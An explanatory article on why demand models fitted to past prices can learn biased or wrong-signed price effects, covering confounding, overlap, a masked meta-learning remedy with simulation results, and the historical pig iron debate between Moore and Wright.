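# How models trained on past prices can learn that higher prices raise demand

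## Why the learned effect of price can have the wrong sign

A demand model is a statistical model that predicts how much of a product people will buy, usually from the price, the date and a description of the product. Companies build these models from their own sales records. They use them to forecast how many rooms, seats or boxes of cereal will sell next week, and to predict how sales would change at a different price. Using one model for both purposes is common, but it causes problems because sellers did not set their past prices at random. Many charged more when they expected high demand. A model trained on the prices and sales, but not on those expectations, can learn a price effect that is far too small, far too large, or positive when it should be negative.

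Suppose a hotel has two kinds of night. On quiet nights, bookings equal 120 − 0.4 × price, and the hotel charges 100 dollars and sells 80 rooms. On busy nights, when there is a trade fair in town, bookings equal 240 − 0.4 × price, and it charges 200 dollars and sells 160 rooms. Raising the price by a dollar reduces bookings by 0.4 on either kind of night. But an analyst who has only the prices and bookings sees 80 rooms sold at 100 dollars and 160 at 200, and the line through those two points rises by 0.8 bookings per dollar.

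The trade fair is a *confounder* because it influences both the price and the amount sold, so the two move together for a reason other than the price's own effect. Economists call the hotel's price *endogenous*, meaning that it is correlated with causes of demand missing from the model. The result is a *sign reversal*, where the learned effect is positive but the true one is negative. Economists usually state price effects as a *price elasticity*, the percentage change in the amount sold for a one per cent change in price. At the prices the hotel charges, its true elasticity is −0.5 on both kinds of night, but the analyst's line gives +1.

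Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, also uses hotels to separate two questions. A chain can estimate how full its competitors are from their posted prices. A high price is good evidence of a full hotel, because hotels raise prices as they fill up. But the chain can't use that correlation to predict how its own occupancy would change if it raised all its prices by 5 per cent.

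The *observational association*, written P(sales | price), is how sales differ between occasions when the price happened to differ. The *causal effect*, written P(sales | do(price)), is how sales change when someone sets the price and all else stays the same. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the distinction with a borrowed example of an espresso machine with a pressure gauge. The gauge reading predicts the boiler pressure very well, but breaking the gauge and forcing its needle to zero doesn't change the pressure.

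For the hotel, with equal numbers of quiet and busy nights, the two quantities come out like this:

| Bookings | At 100 dollars | At 200 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | 80 (in the records) | 40 (never happened) |
| Busy night | 200 (never happened) | 160 (in the records) |
| Average over nights on which the hotel charged this price | 80 | 160 |
| Average if the hotel set this price every night | 140 | 100 |

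The third row is the observational association and the fourth is the causal one. The records are missing half of the numbers needed to calculate the fourth row.

### The omitted-variable formula

The size of the error follows from a short derivation. Write sales on a given night as

sales = a + β × price + γ × u + noise

where β is the true slope, u is the missing variable (1 on busy nights, 0 on quiet ones), γ is its effect on demand, and the noise has nothing to do with the price. A least-squares line of sales on price alone has the slope Cov(price, sales) / Var(price). Putting the equation for sales into the covariance gives β × Var(price) + γ × Cov(price, u), and dividing by the variance gives

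learned slope = β + γ × Cov(price, u) / Var(price).

In the hotel γ is 120. The average price is 150 dollars and every night's price lies 50 dollars from it, so the variance is 2,500. On each night u lies 0.5 from its own average, always on the same side as the price, so the covariance is 25. The ratio is 0.01, and −0.4 + 120 × 0.01 = 0.8, as before. (The share of busy nights drops out, since it scales the covariance and the variance by the same factor.)

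If the true slope is negative, the learned slope is positive when γ × Cov(price, u) / Var(price) is larger than the true slope's absolute value. In the hotel example, this term is 1.2, three times the true slope's absolute value of 0.4.

A hotel that raises its price only slightly for a trade fair leaves more misleading records than one that raises it a lot, because when there are only two prices, the ratio equals one divided by the gap between them. If the hotel charged 120 dollars on busy nights instead of 200, it would sell 192 rooms and the learned slope would be 5.6 bookings per dollar. If it charged 400, it would sell 80 rooms, the same as on a quiet night, and the learned slope would be zero. Price changes made for unrelated reasons help because they increase the variance without changing the covariance, but they must be large. The hotel would need to add random variation with a standard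 deviation of about 71 dollars to its original two prices just to bring the learned slope down to zero.

The formula also covers sellers who cut prices when demand is high. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (Hong, Hwang and Shankar, 2026) works through the case of a shop that offers deeper discounts when it expects strong demand. The covariance is then negative, and the learned effect has the right sign but is too large, because the model attributes to the discount some sales that would have happened anyway. The direction of the error depends on the *pricing policy*, the rule or habit the seller used to set past prices. The sign reverses only when a missing variable pushes price and sales in the same direction, strongly enough to outweigh the true effect of price.

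### Why more data or a better model does not help

More nights from the same hotel would add more points at the same two places. The analyst would become very sure of 0.8.

A more flexible model doesn't help either. In *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the formula that doesn't assume linear effects. They assume only that the input and the missing variable each add their own effect to the outcome. The model with the smallest squared error then equals the true effect of the input plus the expected effect of the missing variable given the input. In the hotel example, moving from 100 to 200 dollars lowers the first part by 40 bookings and raises the second by 120, because a price of 200 dollars always means a busy night. A perfectly trained network therefore predicts 80 more bookings at the higher price. The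 paper focuses on medical images rather than prices. In its simulations, the estimates stayed biased as the training set grew, and the bias was larger when the missing variable mattered more.

Hong and colleagues ran a similar check on simulated shop data, where they knew the true response to every price. They generated sales of 40 facial-tissue products in 731 stores, in two versions that shared every random draw and differed only in whether discounts responded to hidden demand. They trained the models on increasing amounts of data, up to 102,340 store-weeks where a model could handle that much. When discounts responded to hidden demand, more data generally improved forecasts, but errors in the estimated effect of a 10 per cent price change stayed flat or grew for every model without outside help. In the other version, forecast errors and price-effect errors both generally fell.

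Econometricians call this a failure of *identification*. An effect is identified if unlimited data of the same kind would be enough to determine it. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2016) gives the example of a university shop that buys hoodies at 19 dollars and has sold them at either 20 or 28. Two consultants, Alice and Bob, get the same plentiful sales records, and each builds a complete model of demand that reproduces them exactly. In Alice's model, the shop earns 1.11 dollars a day when the price is 20 dollars and 1.00 when it is 28, so she recommends 20. In Bob's, it earns 1.07 and 1.36, so he recommends 28. Alice is right if the shop picked its prices at random, and Bob is right if it tended to cut the price on days with a home game and nothing else linked price to demand. The sales records can't show which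 of them is right, because that depends on how the shop chose its prices.

An analyst can still bound the bias by judging how much the missing variables could explain at most. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) shows that this works for a wide class of machine-learned models. The bound would not be very reassuring for the hotel, where the missing variable explains all of the variation in price.

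### Recording the confounder may not be enough

The obvious fix is to add a column for "busy night". The hoodie shop could similarly add game days to its records. If game days were the only link between price and demand, only Bob's model would then fit the records, because the shop charged both prices on both kinds of day.

The hotel never did that. Its price is always 200 dollars on busy nights and always 100 on quiet ones, so the new column repeats the price column in other units. Fit bookings to both columns and every one of these models matches every night exactly:

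- a price effect of −0.4 and a busy-night effect of 120
- a price effect of 0 and a busy-night effect of 80
- a price effect of 0.8 and a busy-night effect of 0

Any other price effect b also fits the data if the busy-night effect is 80 − 100 × b. The price effect the software returns depends on details such as the order of the columns or the penalty on large coefficients.

The missing condition is *overlap*, which epidemiologists call positivity. It requires the seller to have charged different prices under the same circumstances. Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, explains it with a fictitious prenatal programme that only the large specialist hospitals adopted. The other hospitals provide no comparison between having the programme and not having it. A regression that adjusts for hospital type still returns a single estimate of the programme's effect, but that estimate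 comes entirely from the specialist hospitals and holds for the others only by luck. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) distinguishes basic overlap from a stricter version, in which the probability of each treatment stays at least a fixed distance from zero and one. Estimates are unreliable when the seller could have charged a price but hardly ever did.

Confounding occurs when the records leave out what the manager knew. But if the records contain everything the manager knew, and the manager followed a fixed rule, they determine the price completely, and no variation is left to learn from. The useful variation comes from price changes made for reasons unrelated to demand, such as experiments, cost changes and mistakes.

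Without overlap, estimating the effect of price requires an additional assumption. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) proves that when overlap fails, there are cases in which no method can recover the effect without restricting what the underlying distributions may look like. Suppose the hotel had tried 90 and 110 dollars on quiet nights. The analyst could then find the slope of −0.4 on those nights and assume that it also holds on busy nights. That assumption is true for this hotel, but it would be false if trade-fair visitors cared less about price because their employers were paying.

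The assumption may also be hidden in the choice of model. In *Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen*, Iyer (2026) trained several kinds of model on simulated shops whose price cuts ranged from 10 to 40 per cent, then used them to predict the effect of a 60 per cent cut. LightGBM, which uses decision trees, predicted about a tenth of the true gain because the trees' predictions stay flat outside the range of the training data. A log-linear model, which extends its curve indefinitely, predicted 16.8 times the true gain in shops where the real response levelled off.

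### Three reasons for an upward slope

An analyst who finds that sales rise with price may be looking at any of three things.

The first is a confounded association, as in the hotel example. The second is demand causing price, which can happen without an outside event such as a trade fair. Bookings themselves push the price up when hotel software raises the rate as the last rooms sell. Demand also affects price when supply and demand settle a market price together, a problem economists first met with pig iron. Adding a "busy night" column to the hotel's data would not solve the problem, because the price still follows bookings within each night. In both cases, the price is endogenous and buyers still dislike paying more.

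The third is that a higher price can really make people buy more. *Giffen Behavior and Subsistence Consumption* (Jensen and Miller, 2008) provides the best evidence, from an experiment that gave randomly selected poor households in two Chinese provinces vouchers that made their staple food cheaper for five months. In Hunan, where the staple is rice, the households ate less of it during the subsidy and more once it ended. The explanation, which dates from the nineteenth century and is associated with Robert Giffen, is that a family close to subsistence gets most of its calories from rice and spends what is left on meat. When rice becomes more expensive, the family can no longer afford the meat and replaces those calories with more rice, which is still the cheapest food.

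Giffen behavior occurs only under narrow conditions. The very poorest households, who have no meat to give up, bought less rice when its price rose, and so did the better-off among the poor. Jensen and Miller do not expect to see Giffen behavior in a whole market. They ran the experiment because they did not trust the hints of it they had found earlier in ordinary survey data. Higher demand also raises prices, and this "could be misinterpreted as Giffen behavior".

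A higher price might also raise demand for status goods, since some people may value a diamond for what it cost, and for goods whose quality buyers judge by the price. Heffetz and Shayo (2009), in *How Large Are Non-Budget-Constraint Effects of Prices on Demand?*, tried to measure such effects separately from the effect of having to pay more. In a laboratory in Israel, people chose between bundles of two unfamiliar American sweets, and the experimenters varied the price on the packet independently of what the sweets cost in the experiment. A one per cent higher sticker price raised demand by 0.09 to 0.18 per cent, often too little to distinguish from zero. A one per cent higher actual cost lowered it by about 1.02 per cent. They then spent 14 weeks in a Tel Aviv restaurant changing the listed prices of two main courses by almost 20 per cent, for diners who paid a fixed price for the whole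 meal, and detected no effect on demand. Neither experiment tested status goods, so the effect could be larger there. For ordinary goods, though, it looks much too weak to make demand rise with price.

This matters because the third explanation, that buyers take price as a sign of quality, can always be offered and is often flattering. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) describes a model that predicts lower demand for some cars when they are priced low relative to similar cars, and attributes this to buyers in premium markets who take a low price as a sign of low quality. That may be right, but a maker may also discount the cars that are selling badly, which would produce the same pattern. A breakdown of the model's predictions cannot distinguish between these explanations, but setting prices at random can. Demand would then still rise with price under the third explanation and fall under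 the other two.

### How the error stays hidden

Ordinary testing tends to favor a model with the wrong sign over one with the right sign. Suppose the analyst holds back some of the hotel's nights and compares two models on them. The first is the learned line, 0.8 × price, which is exactly right every night. The second has the true slope but no information on trade fairs, so it predicts the average, 180 − 0.4 × price. It predicts 140 rooms when the hotel sold 80, and 100 when it sold 160. Because it misses by 60 rooms every night, any standard test would reject it. Athey makes the general point that if prices and quantities rise together in the data, a model with the true causal effect will fit a test set of the same kind less well.

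The test is a fair measure of *on-policy* prediction, meaning prediction under the pricing policy that produced the training data. As long as the hotel keeps that policy, the learned line predicts bookings very well. It fails *off-policy*, when someone uses it to choose prices. According to the line, bookings and revenue both keep rising with price, so the best price is the highest one allowed. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) derives this result for firms that fit a demand curve and then maximise predicted profit, showing that they choose the highest allowed price whenever the fitted slope is zero or positive. If the hotel's maximum price is 400 dollars, the line predicts 320 bookings a night at that price. The hotel would actually get 80 on busy nights and none on quiet ones, and its average revenue would fall from 20,000 dollars a night to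 16,000.

A hotel would at least discover a mistake that large. If it refitted the line after equally long periods under the old and new prices, the slope would already be about −0.24. A hotel that used the model only to raise its busy-night price slightly could take much longer to notice the mistake.

Forecast accuracy can also be a poor basis for choosing between versions of one model. In Iyer's simulated shops, merchants planned their promotions for weeks they expected to be strong. Across different kinds of model, the better forecasters were also somewhat better at predicting the effect of new price plans. But among twelve versions of a single neural model, this relationship could reverse. In one setting the rank correlation was −0.69, so the best forecasters tended to be the worst at predicting the effect of a new plan. The correlation was −0.05 in the same kind of shop when promotions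 were tied even more closely to demand, and positive when promotions were placed at random.

With real sales data, nobody knows what would have sold at other prices, so Hong and colleagues could only check the direction of the predicted effect. Using records from the Dominick's supermarket chain, they asked several models what a 10 per cent price rise would do to sales of crackers and breakfast cereals. The model that forecast sales most accurately in each category failed to predict a fall in about one case in six. Confounding may not be the only reason, because noise can also make a flexible model get the sign wrong in places. A method that uses outside information to isolate the price effect predicted a fall every time, but this perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the method estimates common price effects for all products.

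Bertsimas and Kallus argue that a wrong model need not lead to a bad price, because the seller's profit depends on the price it picks, not on the model's accuracy. They prove that if average demand falls in a straight line as price rises, and the confounding error is small relative to the size of the market, the chosen price loses only a limited share of the best possible profit. This guarantee no longer holds when the error reaches about 17 per cent of the market. In the hotel example, the error is 60 rooms out of 180, or a third. Their guarantees are stronger for sellers who discount when demand is high, which is the case where the learned effect of price has the right sign. On real car-loan offers, the predictive approach did detectably worse than the best interest rate in some settings but not in others. A method that accounted for the recorded confounders recovered 36 to 70 per cent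 of the profit that the predictive approach lost.

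## Stores with well-informed managers: how good pricing reverses the slope

The hotel's records were misleading because demand changed from night to night. A chain of stores can have the same problem even if demand at each store never changes, because some stores have more customers than others and their managers know it. *Causal Identification in Multi-Task Demand Learning with Confounding* (Gupta and Kamble, 2026) studies this situation. A retailer would like a separate demand curve for every store, but a typical store has charged only two or three prices, too few to fit a reliable line. The usual solution is to combine the records of many stores, but the combined records also reflect differences between stores that the managers took into account when they set prices.

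### The pooled slope

In Gupta and Kamble's main example, each store's sales equal an intercept (what the store would sell at a price of zero) minus the price, plus noise. The intercepts average 10, with a variance of 1. Revenue is price × (intercept − price), which is highest when the price is half the intercept. Each manager knows the store's intercept and charges half of it, give or take a small random error. The analyst has the prices and sales but not the intercepts.

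Suppose first that managers make no errors and sales have no noise. A store with an intercept of 9 charges 4.50 dollars and sells 4.5 units. A store with an intercept of 11 charges 5.50 dollars and sells 5.5 units. Every store sells as many units as its price in dollars, so a line through the stores' prices and sales rises by one unit per dollar, although demand at each store falls by one unit per dollar.

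Now add the errors. Write a for the intercept, e for the manager's error and σ for its standard deviation:

price = a/2 + e

sales = a − price + noise = a/2 − e + noise

Half the intercept has a variance of 1/4. The covariance of price and sales is therefore 1/4 − σ², the variance of price is 1/4 + σ², and a line fitted to all the stores together has the slope

pooled slope = (1/4 − σ²) / (1/4 + σ²).

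This is the omitted-variable formula with the intercept as the missing variable.

| Standard deviation of pricing errors | Share of price variation due to demand | Pooled slope (true slope −1) | Revenue lost through the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | +1 | None |
| 0.25 | 80% | +0.6 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 20% | −0.6 | 4% |

The pattern holds for other true slopes too. If demand falls by b units per dollar and ρ is the share of price variation due to demand, the pooled slope is b × (2ρ − 1). This slope is positive when demand accounts for more than half of the variation in prices. If the managers price perfectly, ρ is 1 and the pooled slope is +b, while the true slope is −b.

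The last column of the table shows that pricing errors lose little revenue. A manager who misses the best price by e loses e² in revenue, because (a/2 + e) × (a/2 − e) = a²/4 − e². Errors with a standard deviation of 0.50 dollars, a tenth of the average price, cost about 1 per cent of revenue and bring the pooled slope down from nearly +1 to zero.

Better pricing here means smaller random errors. Managers who adjust prices too little in response to demand can leave even more misleading records than good managers do, as the hotel with a small trade-fair surcharge did. If every manager moved the price only half as far from 5 dollars as they should, with the same random errors of 0.25, the pooled slope would be +1 instead of +0.6.

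Store managers in large American chains don't typically have this much freedom. *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2017) found that most food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores. A pooled model of one product in such a chain therefore has few price differences between stores from which to learn the wrong slope. But the argument also applies across products in one catalogue, because a retailer may well charge more for the items it expects to be popular.

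Real store data can also make demand look more sensitive to price than it is. Bray, Stamatopoulos and Sanders (2024), in *Observational price variation in scanner data does not reproduce experimental price elasticities*, compared a grocery pricing experiment with ordinary price changes. The experiment gave an average elasticity of −0.34 and the ordinary changes gave −1.97, so the observational estimate had the right sign but was far too large in magnitude. Controlling for promotions or using wholesale prices as an instrument did not close the gap.

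### What an optimiser does with the pooled line

With pricing errors of 0.25, the pooled line is sales = 2 + 0.6 × price. It passes through the average store, which charges 5 dollars and sells 5 units. As with the hotel, predicted revenue keeps rising with price, so an optimiser picks the highest price the retailer allows. If that is 6 dollars, the line predicts revenue of 33.60 dollars per store, but the stores would average 24 dollars, less than the 25.19 dollars they earned when the managers set the prices. If the limit is 10 dollars, the line predicts revenue of 80 dollars per store, but the average store would sell nothing.

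A slope with the right sign can still lead to a price almost as bad. If the pricing errors had a standard deviation of 0.75, the pooled slope would be about −0.38, and the optimiser would recommend 9 dollars to every store, a price at which the average store would sell one unit.

Models that work with percentages have a similar weakness. *Why Analyst Overconfidence About the Functional Form of Demand Models Can Lead to Overpricing* (Montgomery and Bradlow, 1999) discusses the double-log model, which assumes the same elasticity at every price. If the fitted elasticity is between −1 and 0, a one per cent price rise always reduces unit sales by less than one per cent, so the model's best price is infinite.

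In *Optimizing ARDL Models for Retail Sales Forecasting and Fair Pricing* (2026), single-product models fitted to real data gave all five groceries positive elasticities, from 0.096 for apples to 0.576 for milk. An optimiser that maximised sales then chose the highest permitted price for every product, including a 25 per cent increase for apples. Only a ceiling based on the consumer price index limited the increases. Well-informed managers are probably not the cause here, because the models predict total retail sales in money terms, which inflation raises along with prices. Fitting the five products together made the elasticities of bread and coffee slightly negative but left the other three positive.

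### Why adapting the model to each store is not enough

A pooled line ignores the differences between stores, which *meta-learning* is meant to use. It trains a model on many stores to estimate one store's demand curve from a few observations of that store. In the version Gupta and Kamble analyse, the model receives all of a store's prices and sales except the last pair, and produces an intercept and a slope. Training adjusts the model so that these lines predict sales at the last price as accurately as possible.

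This seems as if it should work, since past sales show whether a store is busy. But the last price contains further information about the store, because the manager chose it knowing the intercept. Return to the example with two observations per store, pricing errors of 0.25 and sales noise with a variance of 1. The best forecast of sales at the second price needs an estimate of the store's intercept, and there are four pieces of evidence for it:

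- the average of all stores, which is 10 and differs from a given store's intercept with a variance of 1
- the first price, doubled, which has an error variance of 0.25
- the first sales figure plus the first price, which has an error variance of 1
- the second price, doubled, which has an error variance of 0.25

The best estimate weights each piece of evidence by one over its variance, so the weights are 1, 4, 1 and 4, out of a total of 10. One price counts as much as four sales figures. If the second price is a dollar higher, the estimated intercept rises by 2 × 4/10 = 0.8. The higher price also lowers sales by 1 directly, so the forecast falls by only 0.2.

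The model is trained to make the best forecast, and only the slope of its line can respond to the second price, so it learns a slope of −0.2 instead of −1. That is better than the pooled slope of +0.6, but it still implies a best price of 15 dollars for the average store, and nobody would buy at that price. As the managers' errors shrink, the meta-learned slope approaches zero. Training on more stores would not correct the slope, because −0.2 gives the best forecasts.

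Manchanda, Rossi and Chintagunta pointed out much earlier, in *Response Modeling with Nonrandom Marketing-Mix Variables* (2004), that managers often choose prices and other marketing activities with some knowledge of how customers will respond. Standard models of sales ignore this, so they miss what the manager's choice reveals about the customers.

A price setter can create confounding without thinking about demand. In the car-loan records that Bertsimas and Kallus studied, the lender set interest rates using credit information and other criteria. They argue that even a lender who looks only at default risk can do this, because riskier borrowers may also differ in how readily they accept an offer.

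### Showing the prices and hiding the sales

Gupta and Kamble's remedy is to give the model all the prices, including the one at which it will have to predict sales. The model can then use them as evidence about the store's intercept, instead of mixing that evidence into the slope. Done naively, this creates a new problem, so the training procedure has to hide something else:

1. Take the store's last price and the most recent earlier price that was different.
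2. Give the model all the store's prices and whatever is known about the store, but hide the sales at these two prices. If the store has other observations, show the sales for those.
3. Have the model produce one intercept and one slope.
4. Pick one of the two prices at random and score the line on the sales at that price.

In practice, they average the score over both prices, which has the same effect with less noise. The method's full name is *decision-conditioned masked-outcome meta-learning*, shortened here to "the masked method".

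The stores that charged 5.30 dollars and then 5.70 show why it works. In the running example, their intercepts average about 10.9, so they sell an average of 5.6 units at 5.30 dollars and 5.2 at 5.70. Both averages come from the same stores, so the difference is due to the price alone, and the only line that fits both has the true slope of −1. Few real stores share exactly the same two prices, so the model has to learn from stores with similar ones.

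Gupta and Kamble prove that the training amounts to drawing a line through each store's two hidden points and predicting those lines from the prices and other inputs. When a store's two prices are close together, a little noise in sales can make its line very steep in either direction. The scoring rule reduces the effect of this noise by giving the slope less weight when the gap between the prices is small.

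Simpler designs fail because the model can work out which price will be used for scoring. Suppose it always has to predict sales at the last price, and receives that price as an input. If the right prediction at 5.70 dollars is 5.2 units, all of these lines are equally good:

- an intercept of 10.9 and a slope of −1
- an intercept of 5.2 and a slope of 0
- an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of +1

The model can choose a different line for each last price, so more data doesn't rule out any of the lines. Picking the scored price at random doesn't solve this if the procedure hides only the sales at that price, because the gap in the data reveals which price was picked. Gupta and Kamble also tried giving the model the other sales figure without saying which price it belonged to. This also worked badly in their simulations, presumably because the model could often match the figure to a price.

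### When prices are locally exogenous

The masked method assumes that managers may use everything they know about a store's lasting level of demand and its customers' sensitivity to price, but do not react to or anticipate temporary ups and downs in sales at the two hidden prices. Prices are *locally exogenous* if, given everything the model receives, the temporary part of sales at each of the two prices averages zero.

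A manager who cuts the price after a bad week breaks this condition. Some of those bad weeks were bad luck, and sales would have recovered at the old price. The records contain poor sales at the high price followed by normal sales at the low one, so the price cut looks more effective than it was. Raising the price after an unusually good week exaggerates the price effect in the same way. How long a price lasts also matters, because a manager may end it early when sales disappoint.

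The hotel also breaks the condition, because it charges 200 dollars exactly when a trade fair temporarily raises bookings. The masked method removes confounding caused by permanent differences between stores, but not confounding caused by events that a manager anticipates at one store.

Gupta and Kamble describe two situations in which the condition is plausible. In the first, a retailer plans its prices in advance without looking at recent sales. In the second, pricing software tests two nearby prices and compares the sales before moving to a new price level. The software can use earlier sales to choose which prices to test, as long as sales during the test do not affect those prices or how long they last.

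The method also requires every store to have charged at least two different prices, with a reasonable gap between them. Gupta and Kamble prove that under these conditions, with enough stores and a flexible enough model, the method finds the average intercept and slope of stores with the same inputs. An individual store can differ from that average.

### Simulated stores

Gupta and Kamble tested the method on simulated stores that differed in both their intercepts and their slopes. Each manager estimated the price that would maximise revenue and experimented slightly around it. Confounding was strong when the managers knew the best price exactly and weaker when their estimates were noisy. The models learned from 20,000 stores, and Gupta and Kamble then measured the mean squared error of the estimated intercepts and slopes on 10,000 new ones. With two observations per store, the results were:

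| Method | Intercept error, strong confounding | Intercept error, weak confounding | Slope error, strong confounding | Slope error, weak confounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled line | 25.8 | 5.73 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Meta-learning | 2.00 | 0.43 | 0.078 | 0.011 |
| Masked method | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| Best possible with the masked method's inputs | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

Under strong confounding, the masked method's slope error was about a tenth of meta-learning's. The method received no sales figures for the store it was estimating, because with two observations it hides both. The prices alone were enough because well-informed managers had set them.

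The pooled slope was clearly positive in the simpler example but near zero in this test, mainly because these managers varied their prices more. When Gupta and Kamble fitted a separate line to each store, the typical error in the slopes was about what price experiments with a standard deviation of 0.5 would produce. In the simpler example, pricing errors with that standard deviation are enough to bring the pooled slope down to zero.

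The simulations also confirmed that the simpler designs fail. When the model received the last price and always had to predict sales at that price, its intercept error was 96.4, far worse than pooling. Giving it the other sales figure without the matching price reduced the error to 8.8. A hierarchical model, the standard statistical tool for combining many small datasets, had an error of 10.1. It pulls each store's line toward the average of all stores but does not use prices as evidence about demand.

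Adding training stores helped the masked method much more than it helped meta-learning. With strong confounding and two observations per store, going from 2,000 to 400,000 training stores cut the masked method's intercept error from 0.95 to 0.60, which is essentially the best possible. Meta-learning's error fell only from 2.11 to 1.99.

Under weak confounding, meta-learning estimated the intercepts better than the masked method, with an error of 0.43 against 0.95, and the two methods estimated the slopes about equally well. The managers' prices were less informative about their stores, so the masked method lost useful information by hiding the sales. Better training could not have made it as accurate as meta-learning, because even the best possible model with the same inputs had an error of 0.85. More observations per store also narrowed the difference between the methods. With five observations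 per store under strong confounding, the intercept errors were 0.26 for the masked method and 0.33 for meta-learning.

A retailer choosing between the two methods would therefore want to know how strong the confounding is, but it can't tell from the sales records alone. Gupta and Kamble leave it to future work to find a test for when hiding sales is worthwhile. The case for the masked method is stronger if the retailer mainly needs the slopes, because in these tests the method's slope estimates were clearly better or about as good at every level of confounding.

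### A British gift retailer

Gupta and Kamble then used real records from a British online gift shop, covering December 2010 to December 2011. Each product takes the place of a store. The shop sold about 4,070 products at an average of fewer than four different prices each, and a product's most common price applied on about two thirds of its recorded days. The models also received a numerical summary of each product's title.

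The methods were compared on two prediction tasks. In the first, covering 2,833 products, the models learned from average daily sales at the two most common prices and predicted sales at the third. In the second, covering 3,132 products, they learned from the first two periods of constant price and predicted sales in the next. The masked method had the lowest prediction error on both tasks, ahead of meta-learning and a shared model that used only the product titles. Fitting a separate line to each product was tried only on the first task, where it did very badly.

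Many fitted slopes were still positive. On the first task, meta-learning gave mostly positive slopes in 10 of 100 runs that differed only in their random starting points and training products. This never happened with the masked method or the shared model, but that is only weak evidence that their slopes are right.

Nobody knows the products' true slopes, so Gupta and Kamble could only measure how well each method predicted sales figures held out from training. They do not claim to have recovered causal price effects from these records. In the second task, a test price could also appear in the training data, because a product could return to an earlier price. The shop had chosen all of these prices, so both tasks tested on-policy prediction, which a model can do well even if its estimated price effect is wrong.

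The slopes are hard to interpret, partly because the records leave out days when a product did not sell. "Average daily sales" therefore means the average over days with at least one sale. If a higher price leads to more days without sales, customers will look less sensitive to price than they are. Gift sales are also likely to rise before Christmas. If the shop changed its prices with the season, the two prices it charged for a product would not be locally exogenous, and the masked method's slopes could also be wrong.

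## Pig iron and butter: the first upward-sloping demand curves and the first instruments

In *Economic Cycles* (1914), the American economist Henry Moore reported a demand curve that sloped upward. He compared yearly percentage changes in American pig iron production with yearly percentage changes in its price, using figures from 1870 to 1912. The line he fitted was

price change = 0.5211 × production change − 4.58

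In a year when production grew 10 percentage points faster, the price change was typically about 5 points higher. Moore put price on the left of his equation. With production on the left, as in the earlier examples, the slope would be about +0.55 (the squared correlation, 0.537², divided by 0.5211), which could be read as a price elasticity of demand.

This result helped Moore defend his belief that rainfall cycles drive harvests and that harvests drive the rest of the economy. American prices had generally fallen between 1870 and 1890, while crop yields were falling too. If demand for iron sloped downward, a poor harvest would reduce the amount of iron traded and raise its price, the opposite of what he saw. With an upward-sloping curve, the price would fall instead. Moore had found ordinary downward slopes for corn, hay, oats and potatoes, and he concluded that the belief in one law of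 demand for all goods was "an idol of the static state".

Philip Wright, then teaching at Harvard, gave a different explanation in his 1915 review of the book. Rainfall changes the supply of crops. If demand for food stays about the same, good and bad harvests produce points along the demand curve, so Moore's curves for crops may well have been demand curves. But rainfall affects pig iron through demand, because a good harvest improves business and industry then needs more iron. The points for pig iron therefore lie along the supply curve, which slopes upward because producers make more when the price is higher.

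Moore's own figures give this some support. The cycle in pig iron production followed the cycle in crop yields by one to two years, with a correlation of about 0.72. However, he had smoothed both series first, which tends to raise correlations. For the year-to-year movements that the smoothing removed, the correlation was only 0.25.

*Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (Abbring, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val, 2025) describes the disagreement between Moore and Wright. Moore thought his curves were better for prediction than textbook demand curves because they described changes that society "is actually undergoing", which is a defence of on-policy prediction. Wright asked what would happen if iron producers believed the curve and doubled or tripled their output, expecting prices to rise in proportion. He feared that Moore "would not stand high as a prophet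 among producers of pig iron".

*The Folklore of H. L. Moore on the Demand for Pig Iron* (1992) treats the story that Moore mistook a supply curve for a demand curve as folklore, and traces it to Wright's review and another from the same year. Moore knew that his curve was unusual, and he did not claim to have held other conditions constant. But whatever he meant by "demand", a producer can't use his curve to predict how buyers would respond to a different price.

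### Why price and quantity are not enough

Working (1927), in *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?*, gave the general rule: whether a fitted line comes closer to the demand curve or the supply curve depends on which of the two varies more. Two equations make the rule exact. Measure the quantity q and the price p as differences from their averages, and write

demand: q = −b × p + u

supply: q = c × p + v

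where b and c are positive, u stands for everything else that shifts demand, and v for everything else that shifts supply. Suppose for now that u and v are uncorrelated. The market settles at the price where the two quantities are equal, so

p = (u − v) / (b + c)

q = (c × u + b × v) / (b + c)

The price contains u, so it is endogenous. Multiplying the two expressions and averaging gives the covariance, and squaring the first and averaging gives the variance of the price:

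Cov(p, q) = (c × Var(u) − b × Var(v)) / (b + c)²

Var(p) = (Var(u) + Var(v)) / (b + c)²

A regression of quantity on price has the slope Cov(p, q) / Var(p), which is

slope = (c × Var(u) − b × Var(v)) / (Var(u) + Var(v)).

This is an average of the supply slope, c, and the demand slope, −b, weighted respectively by the shares of the variation that come from demand and from supply. With b = c = 1, Var(u) = 4 and Var(v) = 1, the slope is (4 − 1) / 5 = +0.6, even though buyers purchase one unit less for every unit the price rises. The slope would be −1 if only supply moved and +1 if only demand moved.

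The same equations describe the example of the well-informed store managers. Apart from noise, sales at each store equalled the price minus twice the manager's pricing error, so the pricing rule acts as a supply curve with a slope of +1. With errors of 0.25, Var(u) is 1 and Var(v) is 0.25, and the formula again gives +0.6.

An analyst can't work backwards from the regression to the demand curve. Prices and quantities provide three numbers (two variances and a covariance), but there are four unknowns: b, c, Var(u) and Var(v). In the example, both variances are 1.25 and the covariance is 0.75. All of these markets would produce exactly those figures:

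| Demand slope | Supply slope | Var(u) | Var(v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 2.22 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| −3 | 0.78 | 17 | 0.84 |

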